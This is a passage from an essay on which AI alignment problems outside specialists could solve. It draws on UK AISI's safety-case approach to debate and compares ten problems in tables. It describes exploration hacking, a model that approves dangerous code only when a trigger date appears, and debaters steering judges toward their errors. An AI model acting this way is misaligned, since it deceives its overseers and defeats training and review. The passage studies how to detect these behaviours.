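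The percentages come from simulated golf and are not precise estimates for research. Szajnfarber and colleagues acknowledge that almost every attempt at golf ends with the ball in the hole, while many attempts at innovation produce nothing usable, so the simulation may overstate how well the crowd would do. When they assumed that amateurs' approach shots were much worse, no mixed arrangement beat the professional on every measure.

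They draw two practical rules from the simulation. The first is to isolate a part that matches an outside specialty, such as a gripper's non-slip surface, which suits materials scientists. The second is to hold a tournament when nobody knows which approach is best and a beginner can make a decent attempt. Their example is the gripper as a whole, which could be anything from a simple clamp to a mechanical hand.

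Bounding the computation needed for debate is an alignment problem that suits a complexity theorist. A training task with an automatic score is better suited to a tournament. A question whose answer depends on several other unsolved questions is harder to match with either a specialist or a tournament.

### From a safety case to a list of problems

In May 2025, UK AISI's alignment team described its method for finding parts of alignment that outside researchers could work on. The team takes a proposal for aligning AI and sketches the safety case that a developer would need if the proposal worked. It then looks for claims in it that nobody can yet support and tries to state each gap as a problem in an existing field. Finally, it looks for specialists outside alignment and funds them to work on these problems.

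Its sketch for debate rests on the four claims described earlier, and each leads to different problems.

**Training has taught the system to play well.** Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the behaviour that a system tries. A system could therefore prevent training from changing it by avoiding certain moves, so that they are never rewarded. Researchers call this exploration hacking. UK AISI suggests testing for it by freezing one debater and continuing to train the other against it. If the frozen debater still does almost as well, it was probably already playing about as well as it could. Specialists in reinforcement learning could work on such tests. Learning theorists could try to explain when training leads to good play, since their standard guarantees assume a convex problem (roughly, one where a solution that small changes can't improve is the best overall), and training a neural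 network isn't one.

**Whether the game rewards correct answers** is mainly a question for complexity theorists. There are known theorems about turning an unstable computation, which one small error can ruin, into a stable one. One of UK AISI's problems is to prove similar theorems about arguments in ordinary language.

**The system will behave similarly after deployment.** UK AISI proposes to keep training the system after release so that training also covers the new situations it meets. Continued training needs a reliable source of feedback in those situations and would still not make the system perfectly honest.

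Being correct most of the time may not be enough if a single dishonest answer can cause a disaster. A developer could average many answers so that no single one decides the outcome. That might work for a forecast, but it is hard to see how to average a thousand versions of a computer program.

UK AISI's best example of a separable problem is "eliciting bad contexts". An AI system might review software honestly in every test but approve a dangerous change if the request contained a particular date. The problem is to find that request without trying every possible one. This would give interpretability researchers a narrower goal than explaining everything a network does, and researchers working on debate could assume that somebody else will solve it and continue with their own part. UK AISI also asks whether singular learning theory could help by estimating what change in the training data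 would produce a given change in behaviour.

In this example, a new connection also appears between the work on debate and the work on interpretability. The people working on debate may assume a method that finds every bad context, while the interpretability researchers may deliver one that finds only those that occur at least once in a million requests. Each group would have solved its own problem, but the safety case would not cover the rarer bad contexts. Someone has to specify how good the method must be, just as someone had to specify the plate at the robot's wrist.

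### Separate problems with connected value

UK AISI says that most of the questions in its agenda are "parallelizable and modular", meaning that progress on one doesn't depend on progress on the others, and that a solver can understand each one without a full picture of the safety case. But it also says that the connections between areas of alignment research are often hard to spot and not completely understood, so the most useful work depends on what others are doing.

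Both statements can be true, because a problem can be solved separately even if the value of solving it depends on other problems. Suppose each of the four claims about debate has an independent 50 per cent chance of being true. The chance that all four are true is about 6 per cent. A theorist who proves one of them raises this to 12.5 per cent. If the other three were already certain, the same proof would raise it from 50 to 100 per cent. The theorist does identical work in both cases, without needing contact with anyone else, but its value is eight times as high in the second.

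This matters for premise 5 because a long list of separate problems doesn't show that solving them one by one will make systems much safer. The list's length is also weak evidence of how much of alignment it covers. The Alignment Project warns that some subjects have more detailed entries largely because its teams and their collaborators have worked on them, and that readers shouldn't take the extra detail as a sign of importance. This is why many of its alignment questions concern debate and other forms of oversight.

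A theorem that is useful in several safety cases can keep its value if one of them fails. For example, finding bad contexts would help even a developer who had never used debate, whereas a bound on the estimator's computing power in prover-estimator debate would be much less useful without that protocol. Other things being equal, a seeker who is unsure which approach to alignment will work should prefer problems whose solutions would be useful in more than one safety case.

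### Five criteria

The evidence from contests and from alignment suggests five questions to ask about a problem before giving it to outsiders.

1. Can someone check an answer at a reasonable cost?
2. Can people solve this part without repeatedly changing the others?
3. Can a capable newcomer start with little background?
4. Has the seeker said how it will use the answer?
5. Will the answer still matter when models improve?

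Importance isn't on the list because a seeker should consider it first, by asking how much an answer would help, and then use the criteria to decide whether outsiders are likely to provide one. Enjoyment isn't on the list either. MIRI hoped its problems would be enjoyable, which helps with recruiting, but a grant can compensate for a dull problem.

A problem suits outside solvers better when their answers are easy to check. A computer scored the programmers' entries in the antibody contest, whereas each robotic arm took a day to judge. Researchers can sometimes build a check where none exists. For example, UK AISI describes a test in which one team trains a model to have a bad goal, and another applies an alignment method without knowing what the first team did. The researchers then measure how much of the bad behaviour remains.

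Defining honesty is a hard case for this criterion. A seeker can reject a bad definition fairly easily, because one counterexample is enough, but can never be sure of a good one, because no proof can show that a definition captures what we mean by the word. Being able to reject bad definitions is still useful if the seeker has people who are good at finding counterexamples, as ARC did when it judged proposals for getting a system to report what it knows. It would be a poor basis for a prize that goes to the first correct answer.

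The problem of systematic human error is harder to divide between psychologists and theorists than it looks. Psychologists could measure how often judges are wrong, and theorists could design a debate that tolerates that many errors. But the error rate depends on which questions are asked, and the debaters influence which questions reach the judge. People might be wrong about 1 per cent of a random sample of questions and half of the questions that a clever debater picks.

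UK AISI hopes for a protocol that stops debaters from steering the judge towards such questions. The psychologists can't measure the relevant error rate until they know the protocol, and the theorists can't settle the protocol until they know something about the errors. The two groups will probably have to exchange results several times, so this problem fails the test even though each half sounds self-contained.

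A problem that is short to state may still require a lot of background. Most long arguments have at least one step where a mistake ruins everything that follows. UK AISI expects accidental mistakes at such steps to do less harm than deliberate ones, and asks someone to formalise the idea that avoiding deliberate mistakes requires weaker conditions on the argument. A complexity theorist could understand that request in an hour, but would have to know how the protocol uses those conditions and how real systems make mistakes to judge whether a formal version is the right one.

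NASA's contests show that a seeker can supply background by writing it down. But the space engineers already knew the rules about debris and gas, and only had to notice that outsiders didn't. Nobody yet has a full account of how advanced AI systems make deliberate mistakes, so an adviser who can explain the question still can't supply the missing facts.

In *A Study of NASA Scientists Shows How to Overcome Barriers*, Lifshitz-Assaf and colleagues describe 14 problems that NASA tackled both with its own experts and through open contests. The contests solved three of them fairly quickly. NASA then had trouble using the solutions, partly because some scientists and engineers resisted, citing procedures and budgets. Some of their colleagues urged them to see themselves as "solution seekers" rather than "problem solvers". Alignment researchers who have spent years on a question may also resist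 an outsider's answer, so it helps to agree in advance on who will use it and how.

The computational no-coincidence conjecture only partly meets this criterion, because a proof would be much less useful to ARC than a disproof. A seeker should say what it would do with each possible answer, and what it would do if nobody finds one.

**Lasting relevance.** Researchers test oversight methods by "sandwiching", which means checking whether a less expert person working with an AI model can match a real expert. For example, a lay person and a model might answer medical questions together, and researchers would compare their answers with a doctor's. UK AISI warns that tasks people can easily supervise may be unusually favourable to alignment methods and hide how those methods fail.

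A good result in such a test may therefore not hold beyond the present generation of models. A bad result probably lasts longer, since a method that misleads people about easy questions is unlikely to do better on hard ones. UK AISI prefers theorems that are meant to last, in which a property holds for any model if a process has enough data, training and capacity, though these theorems don't specify how much is enough.

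Better models can also make a problem obsolete by solving it, as happened with ARC's conjecture about estimators. AI systems have so far done best on the problems that are easiest to check and need the least background, so a seeker should try these systems first on such problems. Human outsiders will probably have more to offer on questions where they have to decide what a good answer would be.

The criteria also suggest how to work with outsiders. If a problem meets the first three, the seeker can publish it and wait for solutions. If the seeker offers a prize, the goal must also be within competitors' reach, as Renaissance Philanthropy's *Prize Competitions* advises. If newcomers need background but can then work alone, a grant with access to an adviser works better. If work on one part of the problem keeps changing the others, people from both fields have to work as a team. Seekers should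 not give a problem to outsiders until somebody plans to use the answer.

### Ten problems compared

The ratings in this table are the author's judgement, and a specialist could reasonably change many of them by one step. "Yes" means a problem largely meets the criterion.

| Problem | Checkable | Separable | Little background | Clear use | Lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-coincidence conjecture | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
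| Computing power needed by the estimator in debate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Recovering the directions that stand for concepts in a network | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Combining people's preferences | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predicting how a trained network generalises | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Eliciting bad contexts | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
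| Detecting exploration hacking | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Systematic human error in judging | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Defining honesty | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deciding whose values count | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |

The next table gives the field that seems best placed to help, a way it could contribute, and the main reason to doubt that the work would be useful.

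| Problem | Field | Form | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-coincidence conjecture | Complexity theory | Posted problem | It may be true but impossible to prove |
| Computing power needed by the estimator | Complexity theory | Posted problem | Real arguments may not be stable enough for the theorem to apply |
| Recovering directions | Statistics, signal processing | Posted problem, with artificial data | Real networks may not store concepts in the assumed way |
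| Combining preferences | Social choice, economics | Posted problem | A system may not follow the result in new situations |
| Predicting generalisation | Learning theory, statistical physics | Grant | Results for small networks may not carry over to large ones |
| Eliciting bad contexts | Interpretability, statistics | Grant | Finding no bad context doesn't show that there is none |
| Detecting exploration hacking | Reinforcement learning | Grant, with access to models | Models trained to do it on purpose may not resemble one that starts by itself |
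| Systematic human error | Psychology with complexity theory | Joint team | Stronger systems may exploit errors that today's experiments miss |
| Defining honesty | Philosophy with computer science | Joint team | A definition may omit an unfamiliar way of misleading people |
| Whose values count | Political philosophy, law | Joint team, to set out the options | No expert has the authority to decide |

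Four of the ten problems are suitable for posting, but the sample isn't random, so this doesn't mean outsiders can handle two fifths of alignment. More importantly, the value of those four depends heavily on the other six. For example, a theorem about the estimator assumes something about human judges and uses correct answers in place of honesty, so it relies on two problems that need joint teams. Recovering the right directions in a network would be more useful to a developer who also knew which bad contexts to look for.

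The table therefore supports only the modest form of premise 5. Researchers can separate some useful parts of alignment from the rest, but they can't yet show that solving those parts alone would achieve much.

A seeker can sometimes improve the odds by dividing a difficult problem further. Levine's question about a two-layer network that learns to find a coin is a small piece of the problem of predicting generalisation, and it is much more suitable for posting than the whole problem. A psychologist could hold one debate protocol constant and measure the errors people make under it, giving theorists a specific set of errors to design against. If the theorists then changed the protocol, the measurements might become out of date, but each round would be a manageable project.

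The same approach helps a little with deciding whose values count. Suppose 900 landlords use a chatbot to write to their 3,000 tenants, and the developer wants to know whether the chatbot should mention tenants' legal rights. If only the landlords vote and 80 per cent are against, the proposal to mention them loses by 720 to 180. If the tenants vote too and 90 per cent are in favour, it wins by 2,880 to 1,020. A voting theorist can work out the result in either case, and may find a rule whose result depends less on who votes. The developer, or a government, still has to decide whether the tenants get a vote.
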